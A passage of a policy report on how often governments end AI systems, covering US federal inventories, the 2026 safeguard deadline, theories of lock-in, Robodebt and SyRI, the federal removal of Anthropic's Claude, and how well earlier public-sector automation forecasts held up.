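The largest gap may have come from the closure of the US Agency for International Development (USAID), which ran most American foreign aid. It had 137 entries on the 2024 list, and the Trump administration dismantled it in 2025. FedScoop's *Trump’s targeting of USAID puts OpenAI’s agency work in doubt* reported that the closure might end the agency's planned use of ChatGPT Enterprise. The State Department took over part of USAID's work, but its own list grew only from 51 entries to 60, so it cannot have absorbed most of USAID's entries. If none of the 137 is among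 the 314 retired entries, total exits were 451 and the rate was 21%.

Brookings could match only about half of the 2024 entries to a 2025 entry by agency and name. Most of the others were probably renamed, merged or reported collectively, but some must have ended.

Some errors raise the measured rate and others lower it, so a reasonable estimate is that about 15% of listed US projects end each year, with a plausible range of 10% to 20%. The Brazilian rate is similar, although courts that had dropped projects may have been less likely to send an update. VA's 31% looks more like one agency clearing out old entries than a normal year.

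### Do deployed systems end differently?

These sources suggest that development projects end often and quietly, while deployed systems rarely end without outside pressure. The evidence for the first claim is good. Brazilian courts dropped 12 projects, all before they reached production, which amounts to 26% of their unfinished projects. Britain's welfare department also dropped its prototypes without an announcement.

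The second half is weaker. In July 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) updated its inventory, and FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* compared it with the January version. DHS had retired four use cases and deleted a fifth. Four of these five had been in operation:

- ICE's model for scoring the risk that people under supervision would abscond, called the "Hurricane Score", had been in use since February 2019.
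- The Coast Guard had used a tool for spotting people in distress in the water since September 2024, although the January inventory called it a pilot.
- ICE had used an AI tool to screen job applicants' CVs only since January 2026.
- The airport security agency had used AskTSA, which sorted passengers' questions for its staff, since December 2024. DHS removed this entry without explanation.

ICE used the Hurricane Score for seven years to inform decisions about people's liberty, but the public learned that it had stopped only because a reporter compared two versions of a spreadsheet. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings speculated to FedScoop that "it didn't actually help them in the way that they intended". If so, ICE stopped using it for the same reason that agencies drop prototypes. But the retirements also came just after a federal deadline for safeguards, and ICE retired the CV tool while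 facing scrutiny over its rapid hiring.

A rough calculation also suggests that, unless deployed systems almost never end, the public hears about only a small share of the endings. US federal agencies listed 1,040 deployed systems in 2025. If only 5% of them ended in a year, that would be 52 endings, more than the 33 that Redden and colleagues found across all of North America, at every stage and over many years. Agencies had far fewer systems before 2020, which explains part of the difference.

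Deployment probably makes a system less likely to end in any given year, but outside pressure is not the usual reason systems end. An agency that has lost interest in a tool can stop using it without a court order. Outside pressure matters most when a system is harming people and its agency wants to keep it, as with Robodebt and SyRI.

Agencies sometimes stop using a system for reasons that have little to do with performance or harm. Government Executive reports that the Trump administration ordered agencies to stop using software from the AI company Anthropic after the company refused to let its AI be used for surveillance and autonomous weapons. Agencies had named Anthropic's model Claude in 25 inventory entries. An agency can keep the same use case with another supplier's model, so an order like this may stop many people from using a product without adding to the number of retirements.

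### The deadline to comply or stop

The United States has also tried to use rules to end risky AI systems. OMB's April 2025 memorandum gave agencies until 3 April 2026 to apply minimum safeguards to high-impact AI, meaning AI that is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. The safeguards include testing before deployment, an impact assessment, monitoring for harm, a fail-safe and a way to appeal. Agencies had to stop using any system that did not meet these requirements.

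An earlier, similar deadline under President Biden fell on 1 December 2024. Agencies that expected to miss it had until mid-October to ask for more time, according to Biometric Update's *Federal departments, agencies issue plans to implement OMB AI policy*. In *AI in Action*, Martorana (2025), then the government's chief information officer, reported that agencies had completed impact assessments for more than 80% of the use cases that could affect rights or safety. That share covered an early version of the 2024 list, before the Justice Department added 124 such uses to the 227 already listed. If Justice had completed none of the assessments for those 124, the share for the full list would have been only a little over half.

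Much work remained at the 2026 deadline. Before the deadline, MeriTalk's *DOJ Says AI Use Cases Grew Nearly 31% in 2025* reported that none of the FBI's nine high-impact uses had a completed impact assessment. AI Analytics counted 445 high-impact entries across government. Agencies reported an established appeal process for 16 and one in progress for 78, considered an appeal process inapplicable for 34, and left the field blank for 317. OMB requires this information only for deployed systems, and many of the 445 were still in development, so a blank doesn't necessarily mean that an agency missed a requirement.

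For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. The table combines the answers and inventory changes with those DHS published in July.

| Agency | Stopped or moved to an earlier stage | Lost the high-impact label |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 4 | None reported |
| State | 1 | None reported |
| Environmental Protection Agency | None reported | 1 |
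| Energy | None reported | 2 |
| Homeland Security | 4 | At least 2 |

In total, agencies stopped or moved back nine of the 445 high-impact uses, about 2%. The true number is somewhat higher, because the Labor Department and NASA said they had paused or removed non-compliant systems but didn't say how many. But some of the nine may not have ended. VA returned some of its four to pre-deployment, and ICE reclassified a licence plate reader from deployed to pilot.

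The licence plate tool shows how an agency can satisfy the rule on paper. ICE had been using it since September 2025. Small, time-limited pilots are exempt from the safeguards, and when ICE relabelled the tool as a pilot, it also deleted the entries on safeguards, all of which had read "in-progress". ICE gave no reason. If it really reduced the tool to a small trial, the rule worked as intended, but readers can't check this from the inventory.

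Agencies can also keep a system in use by removing its high-impact label. The Energy Department did this for two Microsoft Copilot products at one of its laboratories. That may well be correct, since an office assistant is seldom the principal basis for a decision about anyone. DHS removed the label from an identity tool for travellers without giving a justification, and deleted the information on safeguards that it had published earlier. Across government, agencies decided that 110 use cases presumed to be high-impact were not. Wirtschafter told FedScoop that many agencies had justified this by saying the AI was not the principal basis for a decision, a test she called "extremely narrow".

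FedScoop found only one formal waiver in use, at Los Alamos National Laboratory, for a document search tool that the Energy Department did not consider high-impact. Agencies had little need for waivers when they could change a system's label or miss the deadline instead. Justice and DHS, which account for 169 of the 445 high-impact entries (38%), had not published updated inventories when FedScoop checked after the deadline. DHS published its update about three months late, and most of its high-impact systems stayed in use.

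The deadline did lead to more disclosure. VA filled in the safeguard fields for all 90 of its deployed high-impact systems, including AI that helps doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams. DHS filled in most of its fields. An agency that has to describe its tests may run some it would have skipped, but nobody outside the agencies has checked the answers. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) argue in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that DHS and ICE still fall short of even the administration's minimal transparency standards.

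The rules have since become easier to avoid. In August 2026 the government's personnel office advised agencies that AI used to help evaluate job applicants is probably not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). Only weeks earlier, ICE had retired its CV screening tool, which it had labelled high-impact. In October, DHS issued a new AI policy that lets its chief AI officer waive any of the policy's requirements, including its bans on certain uses (FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026)).

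## Is government use of AI hard to reverse?

US agencies end about 15% of their listed AI projects each year, so they can drop individual tools. Lock-in occurs when a system is so hard to leave that it stays even when better options exist. Scholars who expect it mostly think agencies will struggle to stop automating a task, change the data and laws the tools rely on, or bring back the people who used to do the work by hand.

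### Four arguments for lock-in

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma. Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but cannot foresee the harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, people and other technologies have adapted to it, and change is slow and expensive. Collingridge still thought control was possible, and he advised decision-makers to prefer options they could correct cheaply after a mistake.

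*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, a 1989 paper by the economist W. Brian Arthur, describes how an early lead can make a technology hard to displace. Suppose an agency values technology A at a and technology B at b, with a greater than b, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds r to its value, for instance through shared training or compatible software. The agency will still choose B once B's lead in adopters exceeds (a − b)/r. With a = 10, b = 8 and r = 0.1, a lead of more than 20 adopters is enough. After that, even agencies that would have preferred A choose B, and B's lead keeps growing. If r is close to zero, no realistic lead has this effect. The political scientist Paul Pierson argued in 2000 that government is especially prone to lock-in, because competitors rarely drive out an inefficient agency and politicians gain little from reforms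 whose benefits come after they leave office.

In *“Cyborg Justice” and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In* (2019), the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof argues that software makes the rules it encodes more permanent, so courts in which judges and AI work together may stop developing the law. The article opens with Estonia's "robot judge", a project that the country's justice ministry later said had never existed, but the argument applies to any software that helps judges decide cases.

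In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues make the broadest claim. They argue that states respond to people partly because they need them as taxpayers, workers and soldiers. If AI takes over those roles, people lose the means to make governments change course. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, compares this to states that live on oil revenue. It says that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, both high-income countries. Oil states can afford to look after their citizens, who more clearly lack a say in government. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this family of scenarios for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI.

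None of these authors wrote a forecast about agencies' software, but each argument implies one that could fail.

| Argument | Prediction for government AI | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Collingridge | Old, widely connected systems are much harder to stop than new ones | Agencies stop old systems quickly once they decide to |
| Increasing returns | Agencies stay with a supplier even when a rival is as good | Agencies switch within weeks and lose little |
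| Crootof | Law stops developing where software applies it | Judges read the law differently and the software gives way |
| Kulveit and colleagues | The more work AI does, the harder it is for people to force a reversal | Outsiders keep forcing reversals as automation deepens |

### The system itself

Long use has done little to keep agencies from dropping systems. ICE retired its Hurricane Score after seven years, and the Los Angeles police gave up PredPol after using it for even longer. The Australian government took years to decide to stop raising debts from averaged income alone, but no technical obstacle caused the delay. Once it decided, it could stop immediately, even though the scheme had reached hundreds of thousands of people.

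Michigan fits Collingridge's argument better. The state switched off automatic fraud findings after 22 months, but took another 11 years to replace MiDAS, the software that made them. An agency can remove a fraud rule without changing the rest of the claims system. But the system itself pays people every week, so its replacement has to work from the first day. Most of the AI in the reversals so far has been a removable part, like the fraud rule.

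An agency is locked in to a system when it wants to stop using it and cannot, so long use alone does not show lock-in. France's family benefits fund has scored claimants since about 2010, but it defends the score and wants to keep it.

### Who does the job afterwards

When a government agency withdraws a system, the task it performed often remains, and agencies frequently return to software to do it. Within 15 months of withdrawing its visa streaming tool, the Home Office was sorting applicants by nationality again, and it introduced new routing software a month later. The department had managed without software only while the pandemic kept applications low.

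Australia kept recovering overpaid benefits after Robodebt failed, but it changed the income data it used. Since December 2020 the law has counted wages when the employer pays them rather than when the person earns them, and employers' payroll reports supply much of the fortnightly income that claimants used to work out themselves. Robodebt had used averaging to guess at missing fortnightly figures, and better data removed the need for this. Its successor is therefore more automated and probably much more accurate.

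Some doubtful debts remained after Robodebt ended. In 2023 the Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the agency had also used another unlawful method. When a payslip did not line up with a benefit fortnight, staff spread the pay evenly over the days it covered. They had done this since long before Robodebt. In 2025 the government responded with a law that made the old calculations valid retrospectively and offered affected people up to A$600.

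Other jobs did go back to people. Michigan's staff took over fraud findings, Amsterdam's caseworkers kept screening applications themselves, and some British councils asked every claimant for the same documents. Estonian judges took back consumer credit claims, though the justice ministry is working on an AI tool for the check that the old procedure skipped. These cases are few, and reporters and campaigners picked most of them. Software seems most likely to return where there are too many cases for staff to handle, as with visas and Australian benefits.

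### The data links and laws underneath

The Hague District Court struck down the law behind SyRI in February 2020, but the Dutch cabinet was already preparing a broader one, which it sent to parliament that spring. The new law, the Data Processing by Partnerships Act, allows named partnerships of public bodies, in some cases with private ones, to pool personal data on matters such as organised crime and unexplained wealth. Opponents called it "Super SyRI", and the data protection authority urged the Senate to reject it. The Senate passed it in 2024, and it took effect in 2025.

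The nickname exaggerates the similarity to SyRI. SyRI searched whole neighbourhoods for benefit and tax fraud, while the new partnerships mostly deal with serious crime or with individuals who need both care and policing. The act also specifies in much more detail who may share what data. But SyRI relied on linking files across agencies, and that practice now has a firmer legal basis than it had before the government lost in court.

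The same layer survived in the other two countries. Australia's matching of tax and welfare records, under a law from 1990, predates Robodebt by a quarter of a century and continued after the scheme ended. Britain's power to authorise closer scrutiny by nationality covered the streaming tool and now covers its successor. Data links produce few complaints because people don't receive letters from them, and several programmes may rely on the same link. Pierson's account of politics fits the evidence best here.

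Law can also prevent agencies from using software. Austria's employment service could not launch its job-seeker scores nationwide because regulators and courts questioned the legal basis. Legislators can also repeal the powers they write into law, so these laws last partly because they keep political support and partly because they are hard to change.

The evidence for Crootof's prediction is mixed. Estonia's courts applied consumer law to a procedure that had no step for it, and the law prevailed. Dutch judges dropped the all-or-nothing reading of the childcare law in 2019, while the tax administration was still using its risk model. In Australia, however, tribunals repeatedly rejected income averaging and the software kept using it. Old code can also block new policy. In May 2022, with inflation at 9%, Rishi Sunak, then the British chancellor, said that many benefit systems could raise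 payments only once a year. About two weeks later he announced one-off payments of £650 to low-income households instead. The explanation was convenient for a minister with little money to spend, but the older systems did need months of notice. These examples concern agencies and simple rules, and no court has used machine learning to decide cases for long enough to test whether case law stagnates.

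### Staff and skills

An agency can switch off software quickly, but it takes years to replace an experienced caseworker. Suppose an agency automates a task, stops training people to do it and loses 8% of its staff each year. After five years, 66% of those who once did the work by hand would remain, and after ten years, 43%. After 13 years, the age at which Michigan replaced MiDAS, about a third would remain.

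The best-documented loss of skills in this record, at the IRS, came from a political drive to cut staff, not from automation. It is still relevant because officials there fear having too few auditors to act on a model's ranking and too few audit results to retrain it. So the people needed to maintain AI are the same people an agency would need to work without it.

There is little evidence that AI itself erodes officials' skills, but a better study comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI before and after the centres introduced an AI aid. The share in which doctors found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so other changes may explain part of the drop, and nobody knows whether AI has the same effect on officials who read asylum interviews or draft rulings.

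Automation can also increase the workload beyond what staff could handle manually. Before Robodebt, staff checked about 20,000 income mismatches a year. At its height, the scheme sent about that many letters a week. To return to the old method, the government would have had to hire a huge number of staff or check far fewer people.

### Stopping the system and undoing the harm

The Dutch, Michigan and Australian systems all stopped years before their victims received full redress, and some victims are still waiting for it. In Michigan, more than eight years passed between the last automatic fraud finding and the settlement. Australians whose Robodebt claims need individual assessment will have waited about as long.

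A state can stop using an AI system with one instruction, but repairing the damage is harder, for reasons that have little to do with technology. The state has to establish what happened to each person, often from poor records, and argue over liability. Some harm is permanent, because a refund does not restore a lost marriage, home or life. If an agency settles a case before judgment, as the Home Office did over visa streaming, no court examines the earlier refusals.

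Exit rates miss all of this. An inventory would record Robodebt as one retired use case.

### The order to remove Claude

In 2026 the US government ran something close to an experiment on whether agencies can leave an AI supplier. Its defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The 25 inventory entries that name Claude exclude the Pentagon's uses. Among civilian agencies, FedScoop found that the Commerce Department used Claude to write analytical reports, the Idaho National Laboratory used it to help with code, and the border agency used it to support document summaries.

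The Pentagon wanted a contract with Anthropic that allowed all lawful uses of its model. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. It argued that the model was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not anticipate surveillance with AI. The Pentagon argued that the military and the law, not a supplier, should decide.

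On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic three days to lift its restrictions on Claude. He threatened to declare the company a "supply chain risk" or to use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats make sense together only if Claude was both unwelcome and hard to do without. On 27 February President Trump told every agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but allowed heavy users such as the Pentagon six months. Hegseth also barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with the company. In early March the Pentagon gave its units 180 days, until about 1 September, to remove the products.

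| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 February | Trump's order. Several agencies cut access the same day |
| 26 March | A federal judge in California blocks the order and the designation |
| 27 August | The same judge rules for Anthropic on most of its claims |
| 10 September | A Pentagon official says 90% of classified work has moved |
| 25 September | An appeals court in Washington upholds a separate exclusion from Pentagon systems |
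| October | Pentagon officials say they have stopped using Claude |

The courts reached different results. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. But she stressed that the Pentagon could choose its suppliers, and the March injunction had not required it to keep Claude. The Washington appeals court, ruling under a separate 2018 law, decided two to one for the Pentagon. Huamani reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) that the Pentagon could therefore continue removing Claude. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

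The two courts also described dependence on a supplier differently. Lin pointed out that a deployed model is static and that Anthropic cannot access it, change it or shut it down. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the appeals judges replied that Anthropic shapes each new version and that the Pentagon cannot rely on systems "trapped in amber". Both points are right, since an agency can keep running an old model without its maker's help, but not for long if rivals keep improving theirs.

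### Days for chatbots, months for the military

Civilian agencies moved very quickly. On the day of the order, the General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on the government's shared AI platform, and the personnel office blocked Claude. The Treasury removed it within a week, and Veterans Affairs suspended it on 3 March. The State Department switched its in-house chatbot to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 "for now", according to a memo seen by Reuters and described in Daily Sabah's *US govt agencies move to cease Anthropic use after recent dispute*. The Decoder's *Federal AI shakeup* calls GPT-4.1 outdated.

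The military needed much longer. Claude was part of Maven, Palantir's targeting and intelligence platform, and reportedly remained in use in the war with Iran after the ban (Ticong, 2026, *Pentagon Used Anthropic’s Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban*). In mid-March the Pentagon's AI chief said it would take more than a month just to start the transition (Bloomberg, 2026, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*). By 10 September, Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge, said the transition was about 90% complete and Maven had moved months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

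Accounts conflict over whether the military stopped using Claude. Several people told the BBC that it was still using Claude in early October, including in operations against Iran. *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具* (吳, 2026) reports both their account and the Pentagon's confirmation that it had stopped. The remaining tenth of the work may explain the difference. Either way, the Pentagon left a deeply embedded supplier in a little over seven months, about a month later than planned.

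The cost is harder to establish, and nobody seems to have published a total for the agencies. Michael said that Maven users much preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT and found xAI's Grok far faster. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the change had no operational impact (Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Neither is neutral, since Michael had recommended the removal and Sankar sells the platform. A former defence official told the BBC that such systems are not plug-and-play and that removing them hurts. Contractors also bore part of the cost. One company changed models to continue working on a Food and Drug Administration contract, and trade associations told the California court that their members had to re-engineer products.

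The increasing-returns prediction failed for civilian chatbots. Staff type ordinary language, and an agency can change the underlying model without converting any records, so r in Arthur's formula is small. The prediction partly held for Maven, because other software depended on the model and each replacement needed testing. But seven months is much shorter than the 13 years Michigan spent with MiDAS.

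The government showed more attachment to language models in general than to Anthropic as a supplier. Faced with losing Claude, the State Department switched to an older model rather than go without a chatbot. The order banned only one company, so no agency had much reason to give up the technology, and the episode is not evidence of how hard that would be. Even the ban on one company was incomplete. Within weeks of the injunction, press reports cited by Lin said that NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying Mythos, Anthropic's new model with unusual cyber skills. NASA had cut at least some access to Anthropic's services shortly before. Agencies could easily leave Anthropic when its rivals offered similar models, but they found it hard to refuse Mythos because no rival could match its cyber skills.

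This exit was easier than most because the president ordered it, Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help with a handover, and OpenAI, Google and xAI were ready to take the work. The speed of a reversal also seems to depend on who wants it. Trump's order reached civilian agencies within hours, while people with false debts in Australia and Michigan needed years of appeals and lawsuits. That is consistent with the worry of Kulveit and colleagues that ordinary people will lose influence, but the gap between presidents and claimants is much older than AI. So far AI does too little of the state's work for anyone to test whether it widens that gap.

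Michael called the Pentagon's reliance on a single model a mistake, and it now uses several. That makes each supplier easier to drop, including for political reasons like these. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in Washington, warned that the next supplier would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

### Why scoring tools may be a poor guide

Most of the reversals that outsiders have documented involve software with one job. A court could strike down the law behind SyRI, and a charity could challenge the visa tool's list of nationalities. A general-purpose model has hundreds of small uses in one office, such as summarising a file, checking a letter or drafting a reply, and often nobody records them. A judge can annul a decision that the model helped to write, but the office can still use the model.

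These models also arrive inside products that agencies already depend on. Courts got AI research tools through Westlaw, and departments got Copilot through their office software. To drop the model, an agency might have to persuade the supplier to switch off a feature. Agencies also can't assume that a ban would stop staff from using AI on their own. One US official told Vincent that he pays for Claude himself and does at home in 20 minutes what takes four hours on government systems. He blamed the limits of the military's platform, which could not run agents or connect to his inbox, rather than the loss of Claude.

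The difficulty of going back depends most on how much of the work AI does. If AI does a share f of an agency's work and the agency has cut its staff to match, going back requires 1/(1 − f) times the remaining staff. Copilot users in the British welfare department's trial reported saving 4% of their working day. At that share, an agency would need 1.04 times its remaining staff, which it could make up with a little overtime. At 50% it would need twice its remaining staff, and at 90% ten times. An agency that keeps its staff and uses the saved time to handle more cases faces a milder problem, because without AI its old queues would return but it could still do the job.

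Experience with scoring tools rarely shows whether government use of AI is hard to reverse, because most of these tools only chose which cases people looked at. When an agency dropped the score, it still had its inspectors and caseworkers. AI agents that handle a case from the first letter to the draft decision would leave agencies with fewer of these staff. Following Collingridge's advice to keep mistakes easy to correct would then mean paying people whose work the software appears to have made unnecessary.

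## How well did earlier forecasts hold up?

Since at least 2016, forecasters have tried to predict how much government work will be taken over by software. Consultants and think tanks mostly expected a great deal to be taken over within 15 years. More recently, some researchers have predicted that agencies will be slow to adopt AI or will fall behind businesses.

### The British jobs forecasts

Deloitte's *The State of the State 2016-17* (2016) estimated that automation could remove 861,000 public sector jobs by 2030 and cut the annual wage bill by £17 billion compared with 2015. It classed about a quarter of Britain's 5.3 million public employees as working in repetitive roles, from clerks to hospital porters, so the forecast implied that roughly two-thirds of those roles could go.

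Reform, the think tank that worked with Deloitte on that publication, made its own estimate a few months later. Hitchcock, Laycock and Sundorph (2017), in *Work in progress*, concluded that technology could replace 248,860 administrators in Whitehall, the NHS, GP surgeries and the police. For most of these jobs they used probabilities from a 2013 paper by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University, who had estimated the likelihood that computers could do the work of some 700 occupations. Reform multiplied 137,460 Whitehall administrative posts by the 96% probability for that work and estimated that 131,962 jobs would be lost by about 2030.

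Both forecasts have a few years left, but neither is close to being on track. The UK public sector employed 6.21 million people in June 2026, about 900,000 more than when Deloitte made its forecast, according to official statistics (ONS, *Public sector employment, UK*, 2026). Part of the rise may come from large organisations being reclassified between the public and private sectors. The increase alone doesn't prove Deloitte wrong either, because agencies can automate some jobs while hiring for others. Deloitte noted in the same publication that leaving the EU might require whole new agencies.

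The civil service's two most junior grades, which do most of its administrative work, are a closer test. They had 131,065 staff in March 2025, or 118,625 full-time equivalents (Cabinet Office, 2025). If Reform's 137,460 was a count of people, the workforce in these grades had shrunk by 5%. If it was in full-time equivalents, like Reform's chart of the wider workforce, it had shrunk by 14%. If the number of posts had fallen steadily towards a 96% reduction in 2030, about 60% would already have gone. Departments were still recruiting at this level, with 17,695 people joining the civil service in these grades and 14,230 leaving it in the year to March 2025.

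Automation seems to explain only part of the fall in junior posts that did happen. Markson (2026), in *Civil Service Statistics*, reports that the junior grades' share of the civil service dropped from 37.9% in 2016 to 24.5% in 2026. Jack Worlidge of the Institute for Government, a think tank, sees "clear evidence" of automation at DWP and HMRC, according to Markson (2025), in *Civil Service Statistics*, but he thinks the main cause is grade inflation. When pay falls behind prices, departments promote people early or advertise the same job one grade higher, which reduces the number of junior posts even without automation.

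### Deloitte's American hours

*How much time and money can AI save government?*, a 2017 report by Viechnicki and Eggers of Deloitte's American arm, estimated how many hours AI could free up each year in the US federal civilian workforce. It gave three scenarios for different levels of government investment and expected the savings within five to seven years, so by 2024 at the latest.

| Investment | Hours freed per year | Share of all hours | Value | Equivalent full-time staff |
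|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 96.7 million | 2% | $3.3 billion | 46,000 |
| Medium | 634 million | 15% | $21.6 billion | 305,000 |
| High | 1.2 billion | 28% | $41.1 billion | 577,000 |

The researchers considered the medium scenario realistic. To build the scenarios, they split government work into 19,125 tasks and assumed an average fall in the time each would take. They measured the fall as the difference between the old and new times divided by their average, so the time for a task that disappears completely falls by 200%. The high scenario starts from that figure, which came from an Army laboratory where automation had made testing silicon wafers about 60 times faster. The researchers then assumed smaller falls for more important tasks, and no fall on average in occupations that need social skill, creativity or dexterity. Even so, the $41 billion ceiling depends heavily on one very successful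 laboratory project.

Nobody seems to have measured how many hours AI freed, but the inventories allow a rough check. US agencies listed 2,133 AI use cases for 2024, many of them still plans. To reach Deloitte's medium scenario, each use case would have had to save almost 300,000 hours a year on average, the work of about 143 full-time employees. The inventories leave out the Pentagon and simple software robots that copy data between programs, both of which Deloitte's scenarios cover. But these omissions are very unlikely to make up the difference, so the medium and high scenarios were almost certainly wrong. The low scenario would have required each use case to save the work of about 22 full-time employees on average, and there is no good way to tell whether agencies managed that.

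### The £45 billion

In January 2025 the British government said that digital technology could save the public sector £45 billion a year. The public sector spends about £26 billion a year on digital technology, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *State of digital government review* (2025).

Computer Weekly's *Will the government be able to achieve its £45bn savings target* uses a minister's note to MPs to explain how officials calculated the £45 billion. About £36 billion would come from simplifying and automating work, £4 billion from moving services to cheaper online channels and £6 billion from reducing fraud and error. (These add up to £46 billion, presumably because of rounding.) The £36 billion was the low end of a range that went up to £72 billion. Officials analysed central government, the NHS and the police, then scaled the result up to the whole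 public sector.

The £45 billion forecast has no target date. In the note, the minister expected the savings "over the long term" and said departments still had to work out what the projects would cost. Laura Gilbert, the government's former head of AI, told MPs that the method was "perfectly good" but the result was "a guess", and that she did not expect anyone ever to announce that the £45 billion had been reached. When an MP asked why the estimate was missing from the June 2025 Spending Review, which sets departments' budgets, the Treasury minister replied that it was a "long-term estimate" of savings and productivity gains (Jones, 2025, *Public Sector*). Departments have a separate, checkable target of saving at least 5% by 2028-29.

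The phrase "productivity gains" also makes the forecast harder to prove wrong. Staff in the welfare department's Copilot trial used the time they saved for work they valued more, which would count as a gain but save the Treasury nothing. MPs returned to the subject in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026). They questioned whether there is enough evidence for such savings claims, according to *Parliamentary reports on frailty and the role of technology*, a summary by Londonwide LMCs, which represents London's family doctors.

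### Predictions of slowness

In *The AI Adoption Gap*, Vaintrob (2025) predicted that the US federal government would fall further behind the private sector in using AI. Vaintrob works at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, and made the forecast to argue for faster but careful adoption. Vaintrob argued that the government's old computer systems, scarce technical staff and slow purchasing would persist, while competition would force companies to adapt. Companies that used AI well would also gain money and experience that made further adoption easier.

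Vaintrob adds that a constant delay can produce a growing gap. Suppose AI's usefulness doubles every year, companies use the latest systems and agencies are always one year behind. If companies are at 2 and agencies at 1, the gap is 1. Three years later companies are at 16 and agencies at 8, so the gap is 8. But the agencies' systems are half as useful as the companies' in both years. Whether agencies have "fallen further behind" therefore depends on whether one measures the gap as a difference or a ratio, and Vaintrob's forecast doesn't specify which.

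The survey data since then are mixed. In late 2025 public employees were about as likely as private ones to use AI at all, and slightly less likely to use it often. That gap is small for a government said to be falling behind, although the survey covers teachers and city workers as well as federal staff. The gap is larger in organisations that have adopted AI. Makridis reports that where managers in these organisations support its use, 80% of private employees use it frequently, compared with 65% of public employees. Where managers give little support, the figures are 44% and 37%. The government therefore lags most in organisations that already have the tools and managers who encourage their use, where one would expect it to be catching up.

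These figures cover a single quarter, so they can't show whether the gap is widening. Vaintrob also noted that the forecast could fail if, for example, adoption became a top national priority. The White House ordered agencies to speed up adoption that same month, which was at least a step in that direction.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI's large economic effects to take decades. They separate progress in AI methods from the building of useful products, and both from diffusion, in which people and organisations adopt the products and change how they work. Methods can improve in months, but diffusion takes longer because organisations have to rewrite procedures, retrain staff and decide who is liable for mistakes. Organisations move most cautiously where errors have serious consequences. Similarly, replacing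 the steam engine with an electric motor brought factories little benefit until owners redesigned the building and the flow of work around it, which took decades.

Much of the record fits this, since most federal projects listed in 2025 were not in routine use and very few European ones involved deciding individual cases. Chatbot use among staff has grown quickly, but most of it is light. Still, most of the evidence about agencies dates from 2023 to 2025, before the best current models, and it concerns only the argument about diffusion, not how capable AI will become.

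The forecast that adoption will take decades is also hard to disprove, because its supporters can count every slow year as evidence and dismiss every fast one as shallow use. A fair test would be whether a large agency hands over most of its decisions on individual cases to a machine learning system within, say, five years. None of the agencies described so far has done so, but the five years are not up.

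### The scores

| Who | When | Prediction | Due | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 2016 | 861,000 UK public sector jobs lost to automation | 2030 | Public sector about 900,000 larger by 2026 | Unresolved, far off course |
| Hitchcock and colleagues | 2017 | 131,962 of 137,460 Whitehall administrative jobs lost | About 2030 | Down 5% to 14% by 2025 | Unresolved, far off course |
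| Viechnicki and Eggers | 2017 | 97 million to 1.2 billion US federal hours freed a year | 2022 to 2024 | Never measured, but AI use was too limited for the medium scenario | Medium and high scenarios wrong, low one unknown |
| Press reports on Estonia | 2019 | A "robot judge" for claims under €7,000 | None given | No such system, and the ministry denied planning one | Wrong |
| UK government | 2025 | £45 billion saved a year | None given | No published total | Cannot be scored |
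| Vaintrob | 2025 | US government falls further behind business | None given | Similar numbers of users, less frequent use | Unresolved, mixed so far |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | 2025 | AI takes decades to transform the economy | Decades | Quick individual use, slow change in agencies | Unresolved, fits so far |

The three older forecasts of savings all drew on the same paper by Frey and Osborne, so any agreement among them adds little evidence beyond that paper. Deloitte and Reform both relied on its automation probabilities, and Viechnicki and Eggers used its criteria to decide which tasks were hard to automate.

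### Three recurring mistakes

The worst mistake was to treat work that software could do as work that it will do. Frey and Osborne estimated whether computers could do an occupation's work, not whether an employer would buy the computers. The number of jobs that go by a given date is closer to this product:

jobs lost = posts × chance that software can do the work × chance that the agency adopts it in time × share of each job that it removes

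Reform's forecast in effect assumed that every office would adopt the software and that it would remove the whole of each job. Suppose instead that the chance of automation for Whitehall's administrators really was 96%, but that 30% of offices would adopt the software within nine years and it would remove half of each job. Then 14% of the posts would go (0.96 × 0.3 × 0.5), which happens to match the higher estimate of the actual fall. The 30% and the half are invented, and any pair that multiplies to 0.15 gives the same answer.

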